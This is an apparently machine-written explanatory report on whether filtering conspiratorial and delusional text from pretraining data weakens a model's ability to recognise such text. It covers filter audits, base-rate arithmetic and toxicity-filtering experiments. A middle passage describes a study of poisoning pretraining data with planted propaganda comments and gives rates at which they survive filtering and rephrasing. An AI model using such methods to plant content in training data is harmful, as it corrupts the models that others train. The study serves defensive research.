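# Filtering conspiratorial and delusional text from pretraining data, and its effect on recognizing such text

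## Conspiratorial and delusional text, and what a filter might change

Language models learn mostly from public web text, which includes a good deal of writing about secret plots and hidden enemies. Some of it comes from people who enjoy conspiracy theories, and some from people who are ill and frightened. Developers can delete such writing before training, as several already do with abuse and hate speech. Deleting it should make a model less likely to produce similar text, but may also make the model worse at noticing when a user writes this way and at responding.

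Suppose someone posts this on a forum (the post is invented):

> The white van is back for the third day in a row. My neighbor says it's the gas company, which is exactly what they would tell her to say. The streetlight outside my window went out the same night my phone died. You people can laugh. I haven't slept since Tuesday and I'm not going to until I know who is running this.

A model could continue the post, adding a fourth day and a second van with the same certainty. Producing or endorsing such claims and reasoning is *reproduction*. A model could also label the post, perhaps for a moderator, which takes *recognition*, the ability to tell that a text is conspiratorial, delusional or toxic. Or it could answer the author. An *appropriate response* neither endorses the false belief nor dismisses the person, and it suggests help where there is danger. Several nights without sleep, for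 example, would be enough reason to mention a doctor.

A filter could separately affect whether a model reproduces conspiratorial or delusional text, recognizes it, and replies well to it. Reproduction depends on what the model tends to write, and later training can suppress that tendency without removing the underlying knowledge. To recognize such text, the model only needs to have learned the pattern somewhere, possibly from articles *about* conspiracy theories. To reply well, it also needs examples of people talking sensibly to someone in a conspiratorial or delusional state. Some of those examples are in the same forum threads as the posts being filtered, so a filter that removes whole threads would remove the kind replies too.

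*CONSPIRED* (Bates, Glockner and colleagues, 2025) found that released models could identify conspiratorial traits when asked but still reproduced them when paraphrasing. Recognition doesn't guarantee a good reply either. A model that labels a post correctly and then rebuts it line by line still fails the person who wrote it. *The Conspiracy Theory Handbook* (Lewandowsky and Cook, 2020) advises anyone talking to a believer to show empathy, avoid ridicule, and praise the person's critical thinking before encouraging them to apply it to the theory.

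### What makes a text conspiratorial

Conspiratorial text explains events by a hidden, malicious group and treats counter-evidence as part of the plot. The cognitive scientists Lewandowsky and Cook list seven traits of conspiratorial thinking under the acronym CONSPIR. Bates and colleagues use six, because they merged "something must be wrong" into "overriding suspicion" after finding that the difference rarely showed in actual writing.

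| Trait | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | Holds ideas that cannot both be true | Someone murdered Princess Diana, and she also faked her own death |
| Overriding suspicion | Distrusts the official account so completely that nothing outside the theory counts | Global warming is just a money-making scheme |
| Nefarious intent | Assumes that whoever is behind events means harm | Drug companies push vaccines in order to control us |
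| Persecuted victim | Poses as both the target of the plotters and their brave opponent | Rich con artists prey on us, but we are wising up |
| Immune to evidence | Counts evidence against the theory as further proof of it | The FBI cleared the politician, so the FBI is in on it |
| Re-interpreting randomness | Treats accidents as part of the design | Some Pentagon windows survived on 9/11, so no airliner hit the building |

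The Diana, FBI and Pentagon examples come from Lewandowsky and Cook, and the others paraphrase passages that Bates and colleagues include. One text can show several traits. The writer of the invented post treats the neighbor's innocent explanation as evidence against her (immune to evidence) and sees a dead streetlight and a dead phone as parts of the same plan (re-interpreting randomness).

These traits concern how a text argues, so a reader can spot them without knowing whether the claim is true. Bates and colleagues contrast this with fact-checking, which compares a claim with outside evidence. The distinction matters because some alleged conspiracies proved real, including Watergate, mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, and Volkswagen's plot to cheat emissions tests. Lewandowsky and Cook observe that people uncovered such plots through ordinary skepticism that stayed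 responsive to evidence, with the help of internal documents, government investigations and whistleblowers.

A filter that dropped every document alleging a secret plot would drop the reporting on Watergate. One that scored habits of reasoning would do better, though not perfectly, since Bates and colleagues note that similar patterns turn up in mainstream political rhetoric. Philosophers disagree about how to define a conspiracy theory because of the same difficulty. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* (Ichino and Sullivan-Bissett, 2024) explains that some count any theory that gives a conspiracy as a salient cause of events, while others reserve the term for theories that also have a fault, such as being insulated from evidence. The definition of conspiratorial text above is of the second, pejorative kind.

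Filtering by source can also remove text by people who don't think conspiratorially. Lewandowsky and Cook cite an analysis of more than two million comments on r/conspiracy, a Reddit forum. Only 5% of the people posting there showed conspiratorial thinking, but they wrote 64% of the comments. Deleting the whole forum would also delete the other 36%, which presumably includes some rebuttals.

### Delusion and conspiracy belief

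Delusional text expresses a fixed false belief, usually about the writer's own life, that the writer holds despite strong evidence against it. The DSM, the standard psychiatric manual, adds that others in the person's culture do not ordinarily accept the belief. Falsity is not a fully reliable criterion, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) points out, someone can have the delusion that a spouse is unfaithful and happen to be right.

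In the interview *Delusions, Conspiracies, and False Beliefs*, the psychiatrist Pierre (2026) recommends that clinicians ask how convinced a person is of a belief, how preoccupied they are with it, and whether they act on it. But the man who fired shots in a Washington pizzeria in 2016, convinced that politicians ran a pedophilia ring there, would score high on all three without any known psychosis. Pierre distinguishes such cases by self-reference. Delusions tend to be about the believer, whereas conspiracy theories are about the world, which also makes them easier to share. The gunman wanted to save children he thought were in danger; he did not think that anyone was after him. *Are conspiracy theorists psychotic?*, a literature review, makes a similar distinction: people with paranoid delusions are almost always the only target of the plot they believe in, and usually no one else believes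 in it.

Conspiratorial and delusional beliefs can overlap. Pierre's example is "gangstalking", the belief that governments or other bad actors single people out for surveillance and harassment. As many as 1 person in 250 believes in it, and believers have formed support groups, so thousands of strangers share the same beliefs about themselves. The invented post would fit in well on one of their forums.

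Philosophers have reached no consensus on how deeply conspiracy theories differ from delusions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In *Conspiracy theories and delusions*, Bortolotti, Ichino and Mameli (2021) compare conspiracy theories with delusions of persecution, the most common type, and find many surface similarities. In both cases, believers can explain away objections. Someone who believes in evil aliens, for example, can answer the lack of evidence by saying that aliens are good at covering their tracks. But opposition to an official account is central to a conspiracy theory, while a delusion may form where no official account exists. Researchers disagree about whether the two have similar causes. They differ most clearly in their effects, since persecutory delusions severely disrupt a person's life, while conspiracy theories generally do not psychologically harm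 those who accept them.

Even so, Ichino and Sullivan-Bissett think nobody has shown why delusions should count as pathological beliefs when conspiracy beliefs do not. They concentrate on delusions with a single theme, such as Capgras delusion, the belief that an impostor has replaced a loved one. Their test is whether the belief comes from a malfunction in how someone forms or weighs beliefs that goes beyond everyday error. They find the evidence for such a malfunction in delusions weak. When asked how he would react if someone told him his own story, one man with Capgras delusion said he would find it "extremely hard to believe", which suggests that he could still judge plausibility. Other people have given up their delusions partly because of counter-evidence.

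A natural objection is that picking up a strange belief from the people around you is much more normal than arriving at one alone. Ichino and Sullivan-Bissett reply that delusions are often responses to intense and frightening experiences, which may make up for the missing social support. They admit that they have no formal way to weigh such experiences against social support, so their reply only partly answers the objection.

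A filter has only the text, so it cannot settle whether a belief is delusional. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, a review of psychiatric work, stresses that one person can hold a belief with ordinary conviction and another can hold the same belief with delusional intensity. Pierre once admitted a patient whose talk of government conspiracies might have passed for delusion, until a look at the website Infowars showed that he was repeating what he had read there. A classifier can detect topic and self-reference more easily than conviction and distress, which leave fainter traces in text. Whether other people share the belief probably matters too. A popular conspiracy theory appears on the web many times in similar words, whereas a private delusion, perhaps about particular neighbors or vans, may appear only once. A filter that works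 from known topics would therefore catch the popular theory but miss most private delusions.

### How a filter fits into training

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Each wrong prediction leads to small changes in the model's internal weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. It produces a base model, which continues text. Post-training then turns this model into an assistant, using example answers and rewards for good ones. Developers filter the data before pretraining, so they would have to pretrain again to undo the filtering fully.

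A document filter is a rule or classifier that gives each document a score *s* and drops the document if *s* exceeds a threshold *t*. Some filters score smaller pieces first. The one in *Efficient Models for the Detection of Hate, Abuse and Profanity* (2024) scores each sentence, and discards a document when a certain percentage of its sentences exceeds the threshold. Lower thresholds remove more text, and the amount can climb quickly. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) gives figures for C4, a large collection of web pages:

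| Threshold on the toxicity score | Documents left | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 311 million | 85% |
| 0.1 | 209 million | 57% |
| 0.05 | 78 million | 22% |

The strictest setting removes almost four fifths of the collection, and most of the removed text probably wasn't toxic in any ordinary sense.

Filtering is the extreme case of data mixing, in which developers decide what share of the training text comes from each source. Developers could cut conspiracy forums from, say, 1% of the text to 0.1% rather than remove them, which would leave the model some examples to learn from.

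Researchers can study what a model has learned by examining its internal state as well as its answers. As the model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, written here as a vector *h*. A linear probe is a classifier that computes *w·h + b*, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and predicts "toxic" when the result is above zero. Researchers fit *w* and *b* on labelled texts and then test the probe on new ones. High accuracy means that this simple calculation can detect the concept from the activations, but it does not show whether the model uses that information when it writes.

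Most controlled experiments on filtering have studied toxicity. For years the usual measure was Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. The service scores each comment between 0 and 1. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that this score corresponds neither to how severe a comment is nor to how many people would object to it. Researchers often picked their thresholds ad hoc. Jigsaw has announced that the service will close on December 31, 2026.

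Toxicity in this sense is largely a matter of tone. The post about the white van contains no insult, slur or threat, so a toxicity filter would probably let it through. Experiments on toxic text can show how a model changes when a kind of writing is removed from its training data, but they can't show that the same filter would have removed conspiratorial or delusional writing, or that a model learns to recognize patterns of argument as easily as slurs.

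### Two expectations

The case for filtering starts from the idea that a model trained to predict text will write like the text it saw, so developers should remove text they don't want it to imitate. *Efficient Models for the Detection of Hate, Abuse and Profanity* says the purpose is to keep models from seeing, and hence learning, hateful, abusive and profane content. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) cites some evidence for this idea, a comparison in which models trained only on Wikipedia produced less toxic text than models trained on other internet collections. The comparison is only suggestive, because Wikipedia differs from the rest of the web in many ways besides toxicity.

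The opposite expectation is that a model cannot recognize what it has never read. Meta acted on this view when it chose not to remove toxic text from the pretraining data for *Llama 2* (2023). The developers reasoned that models built on Llama 2 might then be better at tasks such as detecting hate speech, and that leaving the text in carried less risk of accidentally filtering out some demographic groups. They accepted that the base model would need extra safety work before deployment. Hartmann and colleagues make the related point that a model cannot learn from text that a classifier wrongly filters out.

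Filtering out conspiratorial and delusional text would probably make a model both less likely to produce it and less able to recognize it, because both abilities come from training on such text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a model trained on enough Romantic poetry, which can recognize new poems in that style and also write them. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found a similar pattern with toxicity, where filtering reduced both the generation of toxic text and the ability to identify it. It is still unclear whether later training can more easily correct bad habits in a model that has read the material or teach recognition to a model that has not. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) argues from its own experiments that the bad habits can be easier to fix, and that developers should test which data to include.

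A filter that removed every conspiracy forum would still leave some conspiratorial and delusional text in the training data, quoted or described in journalism, debunking sites and psychiatric writing. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, for example, prints a long first-person account by a woman who believed that aliens had taken over her body and that she alone in the world knew of it. A model could learn a good deal from this secondhand material, including the names of the theories and what clinicians make of them. It would learn far less about how such posts look in their original form, without someone else's commentary.

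## What filters take out of web text and what they leave

Most developers filter web text before pretraining, but hardly any list conspiratorial or delusional writing among their targets. Their filters target insults, slurs, pornography, personal data and poor writing. These filters still change how much conspiratorial text a model is trained on, mostly by accident. They also misclassify some of the news stories and case reports from which a model could learn about such text secondhand.

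### What developers say they remove

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on English-language models and sorted the methods for reducing harmful text into eight kinds. The survey did not test conspiratorial text, so the last column of this table is an inference from how each method works.

| Method | How it works | Probable effect on conspiratorial text |
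|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Train only on collections such as Wikipedia and books | Excludes most of it, along with the rest of the web |
| Document seeding | Start from chosen pages, such as links with at least three upvotes on Reddit | Keeps whatever was popular |
| Quality filter | Keep pages that resemble Wikipedia or similar text | Drops rambling posts and keeps polished articles |
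| Toxicity classifier | Score text for abuse or hate | Misses calm or frightened posts |
| Word lists and rules | Drop text that contains listed words | Misses posts without slurs or sexual terms |
| Website blacklist | Drop everything from listed sites | Drops listed sites but misses comments elsewhere |
| Human involvement | Have people choose sites or judge examples | Depends on the people |
| Safety policy | Apply the developer's own policy | Unknown |

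None of the eight targets conspiratorial or delusional text. Stranisci and Hardmeier searched the reports for words as general as "data" and "filter", so they would probably have noticed such a filter. They found no mention of any method for ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, though the developers may have filtered without saying so. They also found that descriptions of filtering have become vaguer over time. For instance, Google's report on its Gemma models mentions only rules and classifiers that remove "harmful or low-quality content".

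A more recent example is Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists duplicates, "not safe for work" content and personal data as the safety-related targets of pretraining filters. The company plans to add detection of individual harms later.

Quality filters removed far more of Beam's data. After removing duplicates, Reflection AI had about 47 trillion tokens of general English web text, which its quality rules and classifiers cut to 6.7 trillion. Some of the discarded text was surely conspiratorial, but the amount would depend on the classifier. Reflection AI tested two widely used classifiers on a small set of hard cases, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. One ranked a good page above a bad page 65% of the time and the other 52%, where guessing would give 50%. The company's own classifier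 did so 91% of the time.

A text can get a high quality score and still be harmful. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on samples from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and looked at text that mentions named people. A quality filter trained on Wikipedia removed 15% of the sentences but kept at least 90% of those that a toxicity classifier or word list had flagged. Another, trained on pages that Reddit users had upvoted, removed 45% of all sentences and kept 69% of the flagged ones. The share of flagged text was therefore slightly higher after each filter than before.

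*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for 34 European languages whose developers did target a related kind of text by blocking websites known for disinformation and fabricated news. The blocked sites include the Pravda network, which published over 3.6 million pro-Russian articles in 2024, apparently to get them into the training data of language models. The developers also filtered Russian-language text by topic, arguing that Russian law suppresses opposing views on subjects such as the war in Ukraine. They believe that nobody had filtered propaganda from training data in this way before, and they concede that they may have lost social and cultural nuance found in places such as forums. Blocking specific websites would remove almost no delusional text, because it can appear on any site.

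### Writing about a harm and writing that causes it

A filter that sorts pages by subject cannot distinguish a flat-earth forum from an article on why people believe the earth is flat. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala et al., 2025) addresses this problem by using three labels instead of the usual two. A *safe* page has nothing to do with the harm being filtered. A *topical* page discusses it neutrally, as a news report or academic study might. A *toxic* page promotes the harm or inflicts it. The aim is to delete toxic pages and keep topical ones.

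Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft apply these labels to five kinds of harm. Conspiracy theories come under "ideological harm". In that category, objective analysis counts as topical, while health disinformation, political radicalization and pseudoscience count as toxic. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o label three million pages. A third of the pages came from Common Crawl, and the rest from C4 and FineWeb, which others had already filtered.

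| Collection | Pages with toxic ideological content | Pages with topical ideological content |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| C4 | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| FineWeb | 0.6% | 2.1% |

The filtered collections have larger shares of both topical and toxic pages. Mendu and colleagues attribute part of the difference to quality filters, which remove shopping sites and leave proportionally more news, health and social topics. Topical pages outnumber toxic ones by roughly three to one in every collection, so a filter based on subject alone would delete about three neutral pages for each toxic one. Conspiratorial text accounts for only part of these figures, since one example of toxic ideological content is a Reddit post abusing conservatives.

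Sorting pages by intent is harder than sorting them by subject. A filter can flag a document wrongly (a *false positive*) or wrongly let one through (a *false negative*). *Precision* is the share of flagged documents that belong to the target category, and *recall* is the share of the target category that the filter flags. Measured against human labels, GPT-4o had 80% precision and 57% recall on toxic ideological pages, so it missed more than two in five of them.

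Because running GPT-4o over trillions of tokens would be very expensive, Mendu and colleagues used its labels to train a much smaller classifier, HarmFormer. It reached 64% precision and 57% recall on the same category, compared with 92% and 88% for sexual content. These scores measure agreement with GPT-4o, so they don't account for GPT-4o's own mistakes. Most of HarmFormer's false positives were pages that reported a harmful event or statement without endorsing it.

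That is a problem for debunking articles, which have to state a theory before they can refute it. An article that opens with several paragraphs on what believers think will look much like a believer's page until the rebuttal starts. A filter that hid individual tokens could perhaps drop the theory and keep the rebuttal, but the rebuttal might then make little sense.

Clinical case reports pose a similar problem. A psychiatrist may describe how a patient received messages through the radiator without calling the belief false, because other psychiatrists already know it is. None of HarmFormer's five harms covers delusion itself, so it might let the report through unless the patient harmed someone. A filter built for delusional text would be more likely to delete it.

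First-person accounts of psychosis are harder still for filters to classify. Someone who has recovered may write "I knew that the neighbors were filming me", and such an account differs from a post written during the episode mainly in tense and hindsight. The hindsight may also come too late in the text for a filter to process it. HarmFormer handles at most 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 English words, so it could process the frightening beginning of a long memoir but not the recovery.

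Posts written during an episode don't fit the three labels. The writer in the invented white van post is not discussing delusions neutrally and does not want to harm anyone. Even GPT-4o, following detailed guidelines, had trouble with milder cases of suspicion. It gave the topical label to a passage implying that only manufacturers had examined microwaves, and that the manufacturers had a motive to make microwaves look good. It gave the toxic label to a passage claiming that vaccines flood the brain with spike protein. The first passage is arguably closer to conspiratorial reasoning, since it casts doubt on all the official evidence at once, but it is politely written and makes no alarming medical claim.

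### Disagreement among filters and readers

Tools for removing "harmful" text can produce very different results. Of the sentences Stranisci and Hardmeier tested, Perspective API flagged 459, while a classifier used to clean Dolma, an open training collection, flagged 2,649. A third classifier matched only 36% of the Dolma classifier's choices.

A later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), also consulted human readers. It compared four pretraining filters with three guardrails, which are models that check prompts and replies once a chatbot is in use. The filters were a list of slurs, a list of sexual words, the Dolma classifier, and a classifier based on posts from banned Reddit communities. The audit ran all seven systems on sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned gender or regional origin.

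The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two systems agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The crude list of sexual words agreed best with the guardrails, at 0.25 to 0.50, and the other three filters agreed with them only weakly. Two of the guardrails reached 0.60 with each other, but Meta's Llama Guard scored only about 0.3 with either. Its developers built it around Meta's usage policy, and the sentences that it flagged and no filter did were mostly flagged for supposed breaches of copyright and privacy.

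Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one, with the option to explain what harm might follow from keeping or removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. Those figures are probably higher than the error rates in practice, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students disagreed with each other on 15% of their judgments.

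Their most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it contained practical information (76 sentences). One example, which the Dolma classifier had flagged, was a plain description of how people scrape and examine warts. Other reasons included that removal would lose a political viewpoint (54) and that first-person testimony was valuable (16). Reasons for removal included sexual objectification, encouragement of risky behavior, slanted political framing (17) and hate speech (14).

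One of the political sentences is close to conspiratorial text. Its writer accuses the Democratic Party of "using the guise of asylum" to bring in large numbers of foreigners as part of a voter drive. Bates and colleagues call this trait nefarious intent. All four filters let the sentence through, and all three guardrails flagged it. A developer using these tools would therefore train a model on this kind of claim and then try to stop it from repeating the claim. One student wanted to keep the sentence so that a model would not lose that point of view.

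Filters also remove a larger share of mentions for some groups of people than for others. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, the list of sexual words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Among people from formerly colonized countries and minorities, the figures were 3.0% for women and 1.6% for men. With every word list and toxicity classifier, a group of women lost the largest share of its mentions. Stranisci and colleagues found that, among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the sexual word list caught 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people.

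Neither study included people with mental illness among the groups it counted. A filter for delusional text would affect them more directly than a word list affects women, because it would target their own writing. If its classifier learned to associate delusion with words such as "voices", "hospital" or "medication", the filter might also remove what they write when they are well.

### Propaganda and machine-written delusions

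Some web text is left out before any filter runs, because websites can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that, among sites with such a file, 60.0% of reputable news sites bar at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Debunking articles from good newspapers may therefore become scarcer in training data.

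Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found signs of the same process in FineWeb, which contains many pages from state media. Among those in English, the share from state-controlled outlets, rather than independent public broadcasters, rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The steep rise at the end came mainly from independent outlets opting out of crawling. The controlled category includes Al Jazeera and Voice of America, so these figures don't measure propaganda. State media of all kinds also make up well under 1% of FineWeb's English pages. Still, FineWeb's filters evidently did not keep state-controlled outlets out.

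How much *planted* text would survive is a question that Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tried to answer with an analysis they call HALFLIFE. They imagined a propagandist who uses software to post comments under ordinary web pages. For a comment to reach a model, the page must allow comments, the comment must survive when software extracts the text from the page, and the page must pass the filters. Graf and colleagues simulated each step and multiplied the results:

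0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

So about 0.13% of all pages would carry a planted comment into the training data, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. Dolma 3 is a newer version of Dolma, the collection whose filters Graf and colleagues used.

The filters stop 94.5% of the pages at the last step, but they reject pages for being too short, too repetitive, not in English or poorly written, so this rate doesn't show that they defend well against propaganda. Pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2%. The filters score whole documents, and one comment under a long article probably changes the score very little. Some developers also have a model rephrase web pages before training, but about two-thirds of the claims meant to influence a model's beliefs survived rephrasing.

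The simulation tested one set of filters, and the planted comments were short question-and-answer pairs. Conspiratorial comments without slurs would probably survive about as often, since none of these filters evaluates the reasoning in a comment. People who believe conspiracy theories also post such comments every day without trying to influence a model.

A newer worry is about people who develop delusions in long conversations with a chatbot. Some reportedly post large amounts of machine-written text about their beliefs, partly hoping to shape future models. Skeptics reply that search engines have kept spam at a tolerable level for decades, and that developers have strong commercial reasons to do the same.

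The evidence for this worry is anecdotal so far, but the worry is plausible because chatbots write fluent, well-organized prose, which a quality filter is less likely to reject than a frightened person's own post. Deduplication would catch near-copies, but a chatbot can reword the same belief each time. A private delusion that might once have appeared on the web in a single post could appear hundreds of times.

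### Rare targets and false alarms

Conspiratorial text is difficult to filter cleanly because it makes up a small part of the web. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 5,000 of the 1,000,000 documents in a collection are conspiratorial, and that a filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. The filter would flag 4,500 conspiratorial documents and 19,900 others.

| | Filter removes | Filter keeps |
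|---|---|---|
| 5,000 conspiratorial documents | 4,500 | 500 |
| 995,000 other documents | 19,900 | 975,100 |

The filter removes 24,400 documents, and only 4,500 of them are conspiratorial, a precision of 18%. More than four out of five deletions are mistakes, although the filter is right about 98% of the documents. In general, if the target makes up a share *p* of the collection, and the filter has a recall *r* and wrongly flags a share *f* of everything else, then

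precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When *p* is tiny, even a small *f* outweighs the first term. In this example, the filter would have to flag no more than 0.45% of the other documents for half of its deletions to be correct.

The developer could raise the threshold instead. Suppose the filter then catches 60% of the conspiratorial documents and wrongly flags 0.2% of the rest. It would remove 3,000 conspiratorial documents and 1,990 others, for a precision of 60%, but it would leave 2,000 conspiratorial documents in the data, up from 500.

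HarmFormer's 64% precision on ideological harm isn't comparable to the 18% figure, because Mendu and colleagues left out most of the safe pages when they assembled its training and test data. Toxic pages were therefore much more common in that data than on the web, and the precision would probably be lower on raw web text.

Filters tend to make mistakes on documents that resemble their target. If the mistakes were random, losing 19,900 ordinary documents out of a million would hardly matter, since a model can do without 2% of the web's recipes and product pages. But in C4, 1.6% of pages, or 16,000 in a million, discuss ideological harm neutrally. If the filter wrongly flagged half of those and 1.2% of everything else, its overall error rate would still be about 2%. Developers who checked only that rate would not notice that the model had lost half of the journalism and analysis that explains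 conspiratorial thinking.

An audit can count such losses but cannot show their effect on a model. A model might learn to recognize or imitate the pattern from the 500 documents that the filter missed, and the surviving half of the analysis might be plenty. Mendu and colleagues left training a model on their filtered data for future work. To measure that effect, researchers have to train otherwise identical models on filtered and unfiltered text and compare them, as several groups have done with toxic language.

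## Experiments that remove toxic text before training

The usual evidence that filtering makes a model worse at recognizing bad text comes from *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, by Shayne Longpre, Gregory Yauney and colleagues (2023). They trained 28 models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion parameters, varying the age of the training data, its sources, or how strictly they filtered it. Models trained with stricter toxicity filters clearly produced less toxic text, but they got worse at recognizing it by so little that the size and cause of the loss are open to dispute.

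### Five thresholds

Longpre and colleagues used two public collections, C4 and the Pile. They used a version of C4 without its usual banned-word filter. The Pile combines web pages with books, scientific papers, code and other sources. They scored the documents for toxicity with Perspective API and removed those above a threshold of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. They also tried an *inverse filter*, which removes the least toxic documents to raise the share of toxic text. On C4, this filter removed documents that scored below 0.06.

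To test recognition, the researchers first fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on labelled examples of the task. They then had it classify new examples from four test sets: Social Bias Frames (offensive stereotypes), Toxigen (subtle prejudice against minorities), and two rounds of DynaHate, a deliberately difficult collection of hate speech. They measured AUC, the probability, in percent, that a model scores a random toxic example above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50.

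To test whether the models produced toxic text, the researchers had each model continue prompts from web text, 25 times per prompt and without fine-tuning. They counted the prompts for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more on Perspective API. In the table, "recognition" is the average AUC over the four test sets, and "toxic output" is the share of harmless prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation.

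| Documents removed | C4 kept | C4 recognition | C4 toxic output | Pile kept | Pile recognition | Pile toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 (inverse) | 92% | 90.1 | 49.6% | – | – | – |
| None | 100% | 88.9 | 41.8% | 100% | 88.6 | 44.4% |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 88.3 | 41.9% | 99% | 88.2 | 43.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | 88.1 | 40.3% | 97% | 87.8 | 41.9% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | 87.5 | 34.8% | 91% | 87.7 | 39.9% |
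| Above 0.5 | 76% | 87.3 | 30.0% | 81% | 87.2 | 35.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | 84.3 | 19.8% | 60% | 86.2 | 31.4% |

The strictest filter on C4 cut toxic output by more than half and recognition by 4.6 points. The 0.5 threshold was a better tradeoff, cutting toxic output by more than a quarter and recognition by 1.6 points. On the Pile, both effects were weaker.

Most of the 4.6-point fall comes from DynaHate. Scores on its two rounds fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6, while the score on Toxigen fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. Of the four test sets, Toxigen is probably the closest to conspiratorial text, because it relies more on insinuation than on open abuse. Its score may have held steady because models learn to recognize insinuation from ordinary text, or because Perspective API, which mostly detects rudeness, left insinuating text in the training data.

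Longpre and colleagues advise developers to prioritize recognizing toxic text during pretraining, since post-training can reduce toxic output later. They recommend the inverse filter for developers who mainly want a model to identify such text.

### Side effects and the role of good prose

The toxicity filters also lowered scores on questions unrelated to toxicity. Filtering C4 at the 0.3 threshold reduced question-answering scores by 2.7 on average, with the largest drop, 4.4, on questions based on web text. The inverse filter raised the average by 1.7.

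One reason may be that toxic documents differ from others in more than tone. In C4, documents with high toxicity scores were about 2.5 times as long as average and generally more similar to Wikipedia and books than low-scoring documents were. Books had the most profanity and sexual content of any source in the Pile. A toxicity filter therefore removes many long, coherent stories, which could weaken a model in many ways.

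Longpre and colleagues also tested a quality filter, a classifier that favors text similar to Wikipedia and books. Its strictest setting discarded more than half of C4, yet recognition of toxic text rose from 88.8 to 90.3, slightly above the inverse filter's 90.1. Toxic output also rose, from 41.8% to 44.7%. High-quality and low-quality documents had similar toxicity scores, so the gain in recognition probably didn't come from training on more toxic text. Training on better prose may make a model better at both recognizing and producing toxic text. This weakens the case for inverse filters, because a developer could get the same gain in recognition without deliberately raising the toxic share of the training data.

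Longpre and colleagues also removed whole sources from the Pile, one at a time. The table below gives the average change on the recognition tests and on the output tests, relative to the model trained on everything. The last row gives the 0.5 document filter for comparison.

| What they removed | Share of the data | Recognition | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −1.9% | −2.1% |
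| OpenWeb (pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted) | 6.9% | −1.5% | −5.2% |
| Books | 6.9% | −1.3% | −6.2% |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | −0.4% | +4.2% |
| "Social" | 1.2% | +0.1% | +0.4% |
| Documents scoring above 0.5 | 19.3% | −1.6% | −26.7% |

Dropping Common Crawl, OpenWeb or Books reduced recognition of toxic text about as much as the document filter did, but reduced toxic output far less. These sources are large and mixed, so dropping one also removes a lot of text that isn't toxic. A conspiracy forum is more uniform than any of them, so dropping one might work better, but the table doesn't show whether it would.

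The "Social" row does not show that a developer can remove forums without harming the model, because the category contains no conspiracy forums. It contains chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system, proceedings of the European Parliament, emails from the energy company Enron, posts from the technology site Hacker News, and subtitles from films and YouTube. A model probably learns little about abuse or paranoia from parliamentary proceedings.

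### How unfamiliar toxic text becomes

An earlier experiment at DeepMind measured how well filtered models *predict* toxic text. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Johannes Welbl, Amelia Glaese and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, filtered for toxicity at thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The same threshold can remove very different shares of different collections. These thresholds look much stricter than those of Longpre and colleagues, but the mildest left most documents in place, at least partly because this version of C4 already excluded every page with a banned word.

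The filtered models wrote less toxic text. The share of harmless prompts that led to a toxic continuation fell from 44% to 28%, 20% and 17% as the filter became stricter. Human raters agreed that toxicity had fallen.

Welbl and colleagues then compared the models' *loss* on different kinds of text. For a text of *n* tokens, the loss is

−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*(token | the tokens before it)

so it is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next.

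| Model | Loss on text scoring below 0.1 | Loss on text scoring 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, unfiltered | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 1.4 billion, filtered at 0.2 | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 1.4 billion, filtered at 0.1 | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 1.4 billion, filtered at 0.05 | 2.47 | 3.52 |
| 417 million parameters, unfiltered | 2.55 | 2.91 |

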